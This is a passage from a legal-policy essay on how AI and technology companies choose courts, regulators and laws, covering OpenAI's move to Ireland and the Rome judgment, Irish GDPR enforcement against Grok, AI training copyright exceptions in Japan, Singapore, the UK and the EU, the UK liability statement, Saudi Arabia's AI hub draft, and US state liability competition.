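In *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court restricted patent suits to the state where the defendant is incorporated, or a district where it has a regular place of business and allegedly infringed the patent. By 2018 the Eastern District of Texas's share of new patent suits had fallen to about 14 per cent, and Delaware, where many companies are incorporated, had overtaken it. Apple closed its two stores in the district in 2019, which many lawyers took as an attempt to avoid being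 sued there. By 2024 the district was the busiest patent court again, with roughly a quarter of new suits. Many defendants have a place of business in the district, and patent owners still want to sue there.

Speed is still part of the appeal of Judge Gilstrap's court. In April 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ordered an antitrust suit against Google moved to California, holding that Gilstrap had given too much weight to how long a trial there would take (Bloomberg Law's *Split Fifth Circuit Sends Google Antitrust Lawsuit Out of Texas* (2026)).

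X and xAI had made a similar argument about speed in October 2025 to keep their antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth, according to Koenig (2025), in *X, XAI Say Texas Best, Fastest Court For OpenAI-Apple Suit*. Judge Mark Pittman had demanded to know what the case had to do with the city. He kept it, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *X Corp. v. Apple, Inc*, but sarcastically suggested that the companies consider moving their headquarters there, so he does not seem to have been trying to attract Musk's business.

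The incentive Klerman and Reilly describe would favor defendants when a consumer contract names the court. Patent owners chose Marshall, so a judge who wanted more patent cases had to please plaintiffs, but X chooses the court for its users, so a judge who wanted more of their cases would have to please X. There is little evidence of this so far. In February 2026 Judge O'Connor dismissed a proposed class action against X by a man whose intimate photographs someone had posted on the site (Law360's *Doe v. X Corp. et al*). A California judge appears to have transferred the case under the clause three months earlier. But Judge O'Connor ruled on the wording of the statute, and a judge in San Francisco might have read it the same way.

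## OpenAI, Italy and Ireland: choosing a data protection regulator

xAI needed a contract to bring its users to Fort Worth. Under EU data protection law, a company can largely choose its regulator by deciding where to put its European office, and its users do not have to agree to anything. OpenAI moved its European users to an Irish company while the Italian regulator was investigating ChatGPT. In 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Italian fine because the move had made Ireland responsible.

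The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers companies that use information about identifiable people in the EU, including foreign companies that offer services there. It governs whether AI developers may train a model on people's posts and what they must tell their users. A regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

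### How the one-stop shop works

Every EU country has its own data protection regulator, so a company with users across the EU could otherwise face more than two dozen investigations of the same conduct. The one-stop shop prevents this. When a company's use of data affects people in several countries, the regulator of the country where it has its main establishment becomes the lead authority. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU, but if another of its EU offices decides why and how it uses the data, that office is the main establishment instead.

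A cross-border case then goes through these steps:

1. Someone complains to the regulator in their own country, which passes the complaint to the lead authority. The lead authority can also start an inquiry itself.
2. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the regulators of the other countries concerned.
3. Those regulators have four weeks to object, for example because they think the fine is too low.
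4. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it revises the draft. If not, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit.
5. The Board settles the disputed points, normally by a two-thirds majority, and the lead authority must issue a final decision that follows the ruling.

A regulator that cannot wait can use the urgency procedure to impose temporary measures in its own country for up to three months. It can also ask the Board for an urgent ruling. Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, did both in 2023. It temporarily banned Meta from targeting advertising at people based on their behaviour without their consent, and in October the Board ordered Ireland to impose the ban everywhere the GDPR applies.

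A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so the regulator in each member state can act against it there. Opening an office can therefore benefit a company a good deal. The regulators wrote in their guidelines that the GDPR "does not permit 'forum shopping'", so a company must be able to show that its European headquarters actually makes the decisions about data. The European Data Protection Board repeated the point in an opinion of 13 February 2024, two days before OpenAI's Irish company took over its European users.

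### Italy blocks ChatGPT and fines OpenAI

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so national regulators had no lead authority to consult. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users other people's data. Ten days later the Italian regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop using the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that OpenAI soon offered to make changes. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April.

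This was probably the most effective action any European regulator took on ChatGPT. Within weeks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people refuse the use of their data for training, and introduced age checks.

OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the block, so it cannot have done so in response. It opened a Dublin office that September, then told users that the Irish company would become responsible for their data on 15 February 2024. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* interpreted this change as an effort to reduce regulatory friction. The Garante sent OpenAI its formal accusations on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) notified OpenAI that it recognised the Irish company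 as OpenAI's establishment.

The Garante carried on regardless. In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), which it announced on 20 December, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had not:

- reported the March 2023 breach to it;
- identified a legal basis for training its models before it started;
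- told people enough about how it used their data;
- checked users' ages.

The Garante sent Ireland only the part of the file about conduct it thought was still going on. It kept the breaches it considered finished before 15 February 2024, because Ireland had no special role then.

### The Rome judgment

OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 the judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 she annulled the whole decision. Her judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), deals only with whether the Garante had the power to decide. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) notes that she did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

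The GDPR has no express rule for a company that acquires its first EU establishment while a case is pending. The Board addressed this in a 2019 opinion, which does not bind courts but was treated by the judge as an authoritative guide. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already made its final decision. OpenAI's Irish establishment dated from February 2024 and the Garante made its decision in November of that year, so the judge held that the whole case should have gone to the Irish regulator.

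The Garante replied that the opinion covered only continuing breaches. The Board had written that the question arose "mainly" with those, and the judge took this to mean it could also arise with finished ones. She added that it must be clear who has the power to decide before anyone considers the merits, but the Garante's test would require a judge to classify each breach first. Other regulators had already passed their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

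In *Establish, Then Escape?*, the law scholars Christakis and Monga (2026) argue that the Rome court was wrong. They think the Irish regulator's power over OpenAI comes from the company's establishment in Ireland, so it may not cover conduct that ended before the establishment existed. If that is right, the judgment leaves no regulator able to punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. They also point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU establishment that about a dozen European regulators are investigating. On the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could stop every pending case by opening an Irish office a month before the first fine.

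The second objection is stronger than the first. The Board's opinion suggests that Ireland can punish earlier conduct, since the Board is unlikely to have wanted cases to pass to a regulator that could not decide them, but no court has confirmed this. Even if Ireland has that power, a company can still replace a regulator that is about to fine it with one that has to start again. The duty to show that an office is genuine does little to prevent this, because a developer with European customers usually wants a real office anyway. In March 2026 the Garante had not yet seen the judge's reasons and could not say whether it would appeal.

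### What Ireland has done about ChatGPT and Grok

As of March 2026, the Italian decision was the only final one in Europe on ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. Soon after the fine, a representative of another country's regulator said its own decision was ready, but no decision appeared.

Ireland has dealt with OpenAI mainly through discussion. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Data Protection Commission (DPC) reviewed ChatGPT Agent, which can book a restaurant table or compare flight prices for a user, before OpenAI launched it in the EU in July 2025. The DPC asked to see how the safeguards worked, and OpenAI improved what it told users. The new inquiries the DPC announced that year concerned a children's hospital, TikTok and X, but not OpenAI.

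The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) has been tougher on Grok. It is the lead authority for X because X's European company is in Dublin. In August 2024 the DPC made an urgent application to the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on European users' public posts. X agreed to stop for good, and the case ended within weeks. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into the training of Grok on such posts. Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a second inquiry, into sexualised images of real people, including children.

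A woman in Milan who finds that someone has used Grok to undress her in a photograph can complain to the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, but the Irish regulator will normally decide whether X broke the law. The Garante still has power over people in Italy who make such images, and it has warned users of tools such as Grok and ChatGPT (Garante Privacy, 2026).

The DPC has also persuaded companies to change their plans without a formal decision. Meta delayed training on public Facebook and Instagram posts for almost a year, then started with clearer notices and an easier way to object. LinkedIn reduced the amount of personal data it intended to use. The DPC wrote that it had not approved either company's training or found it lawful. The companies made these changes before training, when they were most useful, but claimants and other developers have no ruling to rely on.

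### Whether companies go to Ireland for gentle enforcement

Critics have long accused Ireland of attracting technology companies with a mild regulator, which would be a race to the bottom. Their best evidence is that eight of the first nine disputes the Board settled under the one-stop shop arose from other regulators' objections to Irish draft decisions, and that fines rose sharply in several of them.

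| Company and year of decision | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram, advertising, 2022 | €46 million to €59 million | €390 million |
| Meta, transfers of data to the US, 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

In the advertising cases, the DPC had also accepted Meta's main legal argument, but the Board rejected it. Critics also cite delays. The inquiry into a 2018 Facebook data breach ended in December 2024, and one into TikTok's transfers of data to China took more than three and a half years. Critics remained concerned after the Irish government appointed a former Facebook and WhatsApp policy executive as one of the three commissioners in 2025.

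The defence of Ireland's regulator is that no other regulator has fined companies nearly as much. RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued* reports that Ireland imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines and almost four times as much in total as France, which came second. Ireland imposed some of that total only because the Board insisted. But the other regulators raised no objections to the large fines on LinkedIn and Meta in 2024 or to the €530 million fine on TikTok in 2025, so they probably disagree with Dublin less than they used to.

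By April 2026 the DPC had collected about €20 million of more than €4 billion in fines, or roughly 0.5 per cent (Data Protection Commission, *Fines*). Most of that came from a single €17 million fine on Meta, and every larger fine was under appeal. Irish law prevents the regulator from collecting a fine until a court confirms it. The courts may now be catching up. In June 2026 the High Court upheld the findings against TikTok, leaving only the amount of the fine and the corrective orders to settle (McCann FitzGerald, *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026)).

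Appeals are slow outside Ireland too. A Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon in March 2026, almost five years after the regulator imposed it. Limited resources also explain some of the delay. The DPC had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of about €29 million. William Fry's *A record breaking year* counts 87 open inquiries, 53 of them cross-border.

The evidence on motive is weaker than the evidence on outcomes. Google opened its Dublin office in 2003 and Facebook followed in 2008, a decade before the GDPR applied. Ireland taxed trading profits at 12.5 per cent, its people speak English, and each new arrival made it easier for the next to hire experienced staff. Those reasons would have been enough to choose Ireland even without a lenient regulator. They also applied to OpenAI, though by 2023 its lawyers must have known how an Irish establishment would affect investigations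 elsewhere in the EU.

The criticism that Ireland's regulator is slow is well supported, but the criticism that it was too lenient fits its early draft decisions better than its recent ones. The claim that companies moved to Ireland because of its regulator is mostly unproven. Still, a company that settled in Dublin for the tax rate also gets the Irish regulator, and it benefits from the delay as much as if it had planned to.

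### New deadlines

EU lawmakers have responded to the delays with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which applies from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox, 2025). The lead authority will normally have 15 months to investigate, and up to 12 more in complicated cases, according to McMahon's *New regulation to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement*. Simple cases have a limit of 12 months. The regulation also sets common rules for how national regulators handle complaints, because differences between their procedures had slowed cooperation.

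The TikTok inquiry took over a year longer than even the longest limit would have allowed. The deadlines probably come too late for the Grok inquiries, and they do not cover appeals, which are holding up most of the fines. A company's main establishment still determines which regulator leads.

### Suing where the user lives

People can still sue a company outside Ireland if it has chosen Dublin as its base. Under Article 79 of the GDPR, a person can sue a company in a country where it has an establishment or in the EU country where the person habitually lives. The woman in Lisbon with the chatbot subscription could therefore bring a claim over her personal data in Portugal. She would not have to wait for the DPC, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a person can complain to a regulator and sue at the same time.

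Few people will sue alone, because a claimant has to prove some harm and the compensation may be small. Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 that about €100 might be appropriate for losing control of data in a Facebook leak.

In May 2025 a German consumer association asked the higher regional court in Cologne to stop Meta from training its AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court heard the case although Meta's European company and its lead data protection authority are both Irish. It refused the injunction on 23 May because, on a preliminary view, Meta's interest in training outweighed the users' interests, given that they could object. The judges supported their decision by noting that it matched the assessment of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which the association had avoided.

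Claimants did better in Milan, in a collective case about search results rather than AI. The court ordered Google, whose European head office is in Dublin, to change how it handles requests to remove links about a person. Adnkronos' *Diritto all'oblio, il Tribunale di Milano ordina a Google di modificare* (2026) reports that Google had until 15 November to let people attach documents to their requests and to give understandable reasons when it refuses. Because a judgment from one EU country can be enforced in another, an Irish office that helps a company with regulators also makes its money easier for private claimants to reach.

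### The European Commission as regulator

Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Grok, cannot choose their regulator because only the European Commission can enforce their duties under the Act. These include technical documentation, a policy on copyright, a public summary of the training data and, for the most powerful models, tests for serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

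A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, but it gains nothing by choosing Ireland over Italy, because the Commission is in charge either way. It also cannot stop an investigation by opening an office. The drawback is that enforcement depends on one institution. If the Commission is lenient with American developers during a trade dispute, no Italian regulator can impose its own block, as the Garante did in 2023.

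The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place. Under the Act, the Commission can ask whether X has documented how it trained Grok. But if Grok made a sexual image of a woman in Milan from a photograph of her, her data protection complaint would still go to the Irish regulator. The Act does not give her a claim for damages, so she would have to rely on the GDPR, national law or, in some cases, the EU's rules on defective products.

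## Laws written to attract AI developers and disputes: Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia

Some governments have openly sought AI business. Japan and Singapore changed their copyright laws to let companies train AI on other people's works without a licence, and the British government proposed something similar in December 2024. Such laws could matter to developers because, as Getty found, a country's copyright law covers only copying done there. Critics fear that these laws create training havens, where developers train models under lenient law and then sell them in stricter countries.

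### Japan: uses that nobody enjoys

Japan's parliament passed Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act in 2018, and it took effect in 2019. It rests on the idea that copyright protects the money people pay to read a novel or look at a picture, and that a computer extracting statistics from the novel does not replace a paying reader. WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise* gives the example of a developer who feeds a painting into a learning algorithm as red, green and blue values.

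The article lets anyone use a work in any way, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not for them or anyone else to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in the work. It gives data analysis as an example, and commercial text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, also qualifies, according to *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes*. The article does not require the developer to have obtained the work lawfully, and it gives owners no general right to opt out. Its main limit is that the use must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests.

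Guidance from 2024 narrows the exception more than its wording suggests. A government subcommittee of law scholars, lawyers and judges prepared it, according to the Copyright Agency's *Japan Copyright Office on AI and Copyright*. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists uses that Japan's cultural affairs agency thinks fall outside the exception:

- generating material similar to protected works, including through retrieval, where a chatbot looks up documents and writes its answer from them;
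- copying a dataset that its owner sells for analysis;
- taking works that their owner has restricted by technical means, such as a robots.txt file, which tells web crawlers what they may not collect.

The agency seems to have meant the last of these mainly for owners who sell their works as data or are likely to. The guidance does not bind judges, and the best-known Japanese lawsuits may not test the agency's view of training. In August 2025 the Yomiuri, Asahi and Nikkei newspapers sued Perplexity in Tokyo over its answer engine. The Yomiuri alone accused the company of copying almost 120,000 articles and asked for about ¥2.2 billion. These lawsuits are about retrieval rather than training, and Perplexity's readers arguably enjoy what the journalist wrote, so Perplexity could lose without training becoming unlawful.

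Japanese copyright owners dispute that Japan is a haven for AI training. In October 2025 CODA, a trade body for Japanese publishers and studios, asked OpenAI to stop training its video generator Sora 2 on its members' works without permission. It argued that Japanese law generally requires consent in advance, so letting owners object later is not enough.

### Singapore: an exception that contracts cannot remove

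Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", which expressly includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. Ratmelia (2022), a university librarian, wrote that the exception was meant to support research and advances in AI. A law firm wrote on Conventus Law that there was "no doubt" Singapore wanted AI investment.

Section 244, the text of which appears in LawPlayer's *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis*, sets conditions for the developer:

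- It makes the copy only for computational data analysis, or to prepare the work for it, and uses it for nothing else.
- It does not give the copy to anyone else, except to verify its results or for joint research.
- It has lawful access to the work it copies.
- The work it copies is not itself an infringing copy, or the developer did not know that it was. The test is stricter for flagrantly infringing websites.

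Anthropic's downloads from pirate libraries, which cost it $1.5 billion in the United States, would probably have failed the last condition. A company could train a model in Singapore but not sell its training dataset there.

The lawful access requirement gives owners some control. A developer may not get round a paywall or break a database's terms of use to reach the material, the Singapore intellectual property office's chief legal counsel explained in Asia IP's *Computational data analysis exception in Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 a game changer*. But section 187, quoted by Legal Wires, voids any contract term that excludes or restricts the exception. A newspaper can therefore charge a developer for a subscription but cannot forbid the developer to train on its articles.

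Singapore's lawmakers also expected copyright owners to try to avoid the exception through choice of law. A publisher could write English law, which does not permit commercial training without a licence, into its website's terms. The Act disregards such a clause if its whole or main purpose is to evade the exception, though Conventus Law (2021) thought it unclear how a judge would identify that purpose. Few cases have tested these provisions. In January 2026 the Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) examined several of the gaps, including how far the exception applies across borders and whether a company can hire someone else to do the analysis.

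The table compares both laws with the EU's general exception of 2019, which resembles what the British government proposed, and with current UK law.

| | Japan | Singapore | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial training without a licence | Yes, if nobody is meant to enjoy the works | Yes | Yes, unless the owner has reserved its rights | Generally no |
| Can the owner opt out? | No general right | No, not even by contract | Yes, in machine-readable form for works online | Not needed |
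| Must the developer have lawful access? | The article does not require it | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the research exception |

### The United Kingdom's attempt

The British consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and set out four options. The government could leave copyright law unchanged, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception, or create an exception from which copyright owners could opt out. Ministers preferred the opt-out exception, partly to make the country more attractive for AI training.

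Creators objected that developers would use their work without paying and then compete with them, and that opting out would be impractical. A photographer whose pictures appear on hundreds of other people's websites, for example, cannot put a notice on each of them. More than a thousand musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios, and Paul McCartney and Elton John campaigned against the plan. Only 3 per cent of respondents using the government's online form supported its preferred option, while 88 per cent wanted licences to be required in all cases. These percentages overstate how one-sided opinion was, because most respondents came from the creative industries and many used template letters.

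AI companies disliked the proposal too. Some told the government that an exception with an opt-out would still be stricter than the law in other countries, and so would not make Britain competitive for training. A developer free to choose between Britain and Singapore would indeed gain little from the British version.

The House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to make AI developers disclose what they had trained on. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 ended that dispute with a compromise that required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI (Fairhurst, 2026, *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*). They had nine months from 19 June 2025 to do so (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*).

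They did so on 18 March 2026, dropped the opt-out plan, which was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", and proposed no replacement. Fairhurst wrote that the government had "essentially binned all of its options" to see how litigation and other countries' rules turned out.

Little has changed since. On 27 August the government answered Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asked for a legal duty to disclose training data. It said it was still reviewing how creators can control their work online and would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes were workable. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to a minister to ask which department was now in charge of the subject (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)).

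### The EU's answer to training abroad

A government that wants to protect its authors from training abroad can regulate the sale of the model instead of the copying. The EU has tried this in Article 53(1)(c) of its AI Act, which requires the developer of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting owners' reservations of rights. Recital 106, part of the Act's preamble, extends this to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where it did the copying. The stated aim is to prevent developers from gaining an advantage by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

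Suppose a Paris newspaper reserves its rights in its robots.txt file, and a company copies its articles in Oregon to train a model. The copying does not infringe French copyright. But if the recital is read literally, the company must have respected the reservation to sell the model in France. The connecting factor is then the market where the model is sold, which a developer can avoid only by giving up its European customers.

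Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can enforce this. Sceptics note that a recital is not binding and cannot add a duty that is not in the article. The article refers to compliance with EU copyright law, which does not cover copying in Oregon, so a company that trains its models there arguably has nothing to comply with. A reservation also limits only the EU's own exception, which American law does not have.

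Supporters answer that the article specifically mentions reservations, and that mentioning them would achieve very little if the rule covered only the few large models trained in Europe. They also see the rule as a condition of sale, like a safety standard for imported toys, and say it does not make the copying in Oregon unlawful. Their reading better fits what lawmakers wanted, but the sceptics' argument from the wording is easier to make. The Google case now before the EU's Court of Justice concerns Gemini's output, so it probably will not settle the matter.

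Even if the Commission wins that argument, the newspaper may gain little, because the Act does not let it claim damages. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission has accepted that their developers need not retrain them where that is impossible. Owners must also reserve their rights in a format that software can read. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court held that a reservation written in ordinary English on a picture agency's website did not count, because software could not reliably read it when the copying took place in 2021.

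OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have voluntarily accepted part of the duty by signing an EU code of practice, whose commitments include following robots.txt when they collect training data. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

The British government considered a stricter version, under which the developer of any model on the UK market would have to license the works used to train it as if the training had taken place in Britain. The government worried that developers would withdraw their products, but conceded in its impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that this had not happened in the EU in response to the AI Act's transparency rules. Licensing every work would cost a developer far more than publishing a summary of its training data, so the EU's experience is only partly reassuring.

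### Whether such laws move training

There is little evidence that copyright exceptions attract the training of large models. American institutions produced 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese ones 15 and European ones 3, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Japan and Singapore have two of the world's most permissive exceptions but produced far fewer models than the United States. American developers rely on fair use, whose scope courts are still deciding, and China has no copyright exception written for AI training.

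Electricity, chips, staff and money seem to matter more than legal permission to train AI. Singapore's copyright exception took effect in November 2021, while the government was refusing new data centres because of the land and power they use. Companies could therefore train models there legally but would have struggled to find room for the computers.

Britain, by contrast, has a strict copyright law and the world's third-largest AI sector. The government knew of no frontier model trained in a British data centre. British companies produced about 11 per cent of notable models in 2010–14, 3 per cent in 2020–24 and none in 2025. The government thinks copyright law is probably one barrier, alongside energy costs and a shortage of computing power. But copyright law can hardly explain the decline, because it did not become stricter in that period, and Parliament loosened it for non-commercial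 research in 2014.

Surveys and spending figures also suggest that copyright plays a modest role in where AI developers locate. About a third of British AI start-ups have considered moving abroad. More than a quarter cited better funding or a larger market as the reason, and just over a tenth cited regulation, which covers much more than copyright. The UK government also compared the global market for training data, worth about £2.2 billion, with £197 billion of investment in AI in 2024. That comparison understates what copyright could cost developers, since most have not paid for the works they copied. Anthropic's settlement alone came to more than half the value of the training data market.

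American academics, by contrast, found that technology and hardware firms spend 5.25 per cent more on research in countries with fair use, and a study presented by a technology trade association found more AI investment where copyright is flexible. Neither study shows whether the flexible laws or the higher spending came first. A country with a large technology industry may well pass flexible laws because the industry asks for them.

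Companies use the promise of investment to seek changes in the law, as Anthropic did in Australia. In October 2025 the Australian government ruled out a copyright exception for data mining. The following April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the treasurer to discuss entering the market and building data centres (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026)). By July the company had tied a $21.6 billion investment to certainty about copyright, which one politician called a "dirty deal" (Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026)). The governing Labor party was divided, according to Stanciuc's *Australia AI copyright fight* (2026).

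In September the Australian government opened a consultation on conditions for AI training and large data centres, including support for writers, musicians and journalists (PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026)). By October leaked proposals showed it was considering a copyright exception for AI after all (Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026)). The plan reportedly included an opt-out like the one Britain had dropped (IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026)).

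This is the clearest sign of pressure on a country to lower its copyright standard. It does not prove that the standard decides where companies train models, because a company negotiating with a government has good reason to say that its investment depends on the law. Anthropic already trains models in the United States, and Australia also offers land, sunshine and a close alliance with Washington.

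Strict copyright law may achieve little even if it does not drive training away. Most large-scale training already happens abroad, so a British rule requiring licences earns British novelists almost nothing from it. A minister could reasonably conclude that the rule loses the country some AI business and gives authors little. The EU's market rule is the main attempt to address this problem.

### The UK's statement on liability for AI harms

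Britain has had more success so far in competing for disputes. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos and supported by the Ministry of Justice, has the job of promoting English law and the UK's courts for disputes about new technology (Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026)). On 7 July 2026 the taskforce published a legal statement on liability for AI harms under the law of England and Wales.

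Six barristers drafted the statement, which covers unintentional harm. They concluded that English law can deal with AI using existing principles of contract and tort, including negligence. A professional might be negligent for failing to use AI. The draft's position remained largely unchanged after a consultation in early 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on liability for AI harms is not legally binding (Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026)), but it may well influence judges. The taskforce published a statement on cryptocurrency in November 2019, and within weeks a High Court judge relied on it in treating bitcoin as property.

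Vos described the aim as "much needed legal certainty", according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) says the taskforce also wants to make the UK a "jurisdiction of choice" for digital disputes. This is realistic because companies can choose English law and courts by contract. A hospital in Dubai that buys diagnostic software from a developer in Seoul can agree to settle disputes in London, even though neither has any link with England.

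A misdiagnosed patient in Dubai has not agreed to English law or English courts. If he sued in London, English choice-of-law rules, which still follow Rome II, would normally apply the law of the place where he was harmed. The statement therefore matters most to businesses that contract with each other, where each side has lawyers and some bargaining power. Because both sides must agree on where to resolve such disputes, a country competing for them has less reason to favour one party than a court like the one in Marshall, Texas, where the plaintiff alone chose.

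According to Legal IT Insider, a developer is not liable when an independent wrongdoer misuses its AI system, because the misuse breaks the chain of causation. An English judge who followed that view could reject claims that American courts are still considering, such as those of the Tumbler Ridge families. But the families' strongest allegation is that OpenAI knew about the shooter's account and did nothing, and an English judge might treat that differently from ordinary misuse.

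### Saudi Arabia: foreign law on Saudi soil

Saudi Arabia has proposed letting foreign law govern data centres on its own territory. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025, to attract foreign governments and companies that want to build and host AI systems there (DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025)). The draft describes three kinds of hub:

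- A private hub is a data centre that a foreign government runs alone for its own use, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- An extended hub is one that a company runs under the law of a foreign country that has made such an agreement.
- A virtual hub is a Saudi provider's data centre where customers' data stays under the law of a chosen foreign country.

Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) compares the data centres covered by the draft law to embassies. Estonia and Luxembourg created the first "data embassy" in 2017 by agreeing to keep copies of Estonian government records in Luxembourg under Estonian control (Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*). Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that applies foreign law to some foreign customers' cloud data. The Saudi draft goes further by offering such arrangements to private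 AI companies on a large scale.

In most cases so far, the location of the computers determined which country's copyright law covered the training. The Saudi draft would let a developer use Saudi electricity under another country's law. It is doubtful that the developer could also choose a lenient copyright law this way, because the draft deals mainly with control over data and access to it. Under the main international copyright treaty, which Saudi Arabia has joined, the law of the country where an author seeks protection normally governs, so a German photographer complaining about copying in Riyadh would expect Saudi copyright law to apply. The draft would also make little difference to someone injured by a chatbot that runs in a hub, since courts usually look to where the injury happened.

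The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, and the government had published no final text by December (Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*). The draft was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026). Analysts had thought the law would help Saudi Arabia obtain advanced American chips, then subject to export controls, because the computers would stay under foreign authority. But Computer Weekly reported that, before the law was in force, Nvidia had agreed to ship 18,000 chips to a Saudi state fund, the first of several hundred thousand over five years. Washington had just dropped a planned export rule that was an obstacle to the deal.

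## American state AI laws and the attempts to override them

Anthropic linked its planned investment in Australia to copyright law. American governors and legislators hear similar offers and threats about liability, because each state largely writes its own rules on when a developer must pay for harm. Many critics fear that states will weaken those rules to attract AI companies, but that fear comes from an old argument about company law that fits injury claims poorly.

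### Delaware and the race to the bottom

In 1974 William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware of leading a "race for the bottom". An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Managers largely choose the state, and Delaware earns more than a fifth of its revenue from the companies they bring. Cary reasoned that a state seeking this revenue will write the law managers like, which tends to make it hard for shareholders to sue managers, and that other states must copy it or lose companies. He proposed federal minimum standards.

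Ralph Winter of Yale replied in 1977 that if Delaware let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would find it harder to raise money, and a buyer could take one over cheaply and replace its managers. He concluded that competition would improve the law. Roberta Romano later found that share prices tended to rise when companies announced a move to Delaware. Robert Daines found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies incorporated elsewhere between 1981 and 1996, but Guhan Subramanian found that this advantage had since disappeared.

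Recent events fit Cary's argument better. Tesla and SpaceX moved their incorporation to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. In March 2025 Delaware's legislators made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals that benefit a controlling owner.

Winter's reply also works only if the people at risk are investors who can refuse to buy shares. Someone injured after following a chatbot's advice probably never owned shares in the developer, so a state law that treats her badly does not lower the developer's share price. Lucian Bebchuk argued in 1992 that state competition works worst for rules that affect outsiders. If states competed on liability, victims would therefore have less protection than shareholders.

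### Why weak liability law does not travel

States have much less to gain by competing on liability, because American judges mostly apply the law of the victim's home state when she is hurt there. About ten states still use the law of the place of injury as a fixed rule, and most of the others start with that law but apply another state's if that state has a stronger link to the case.

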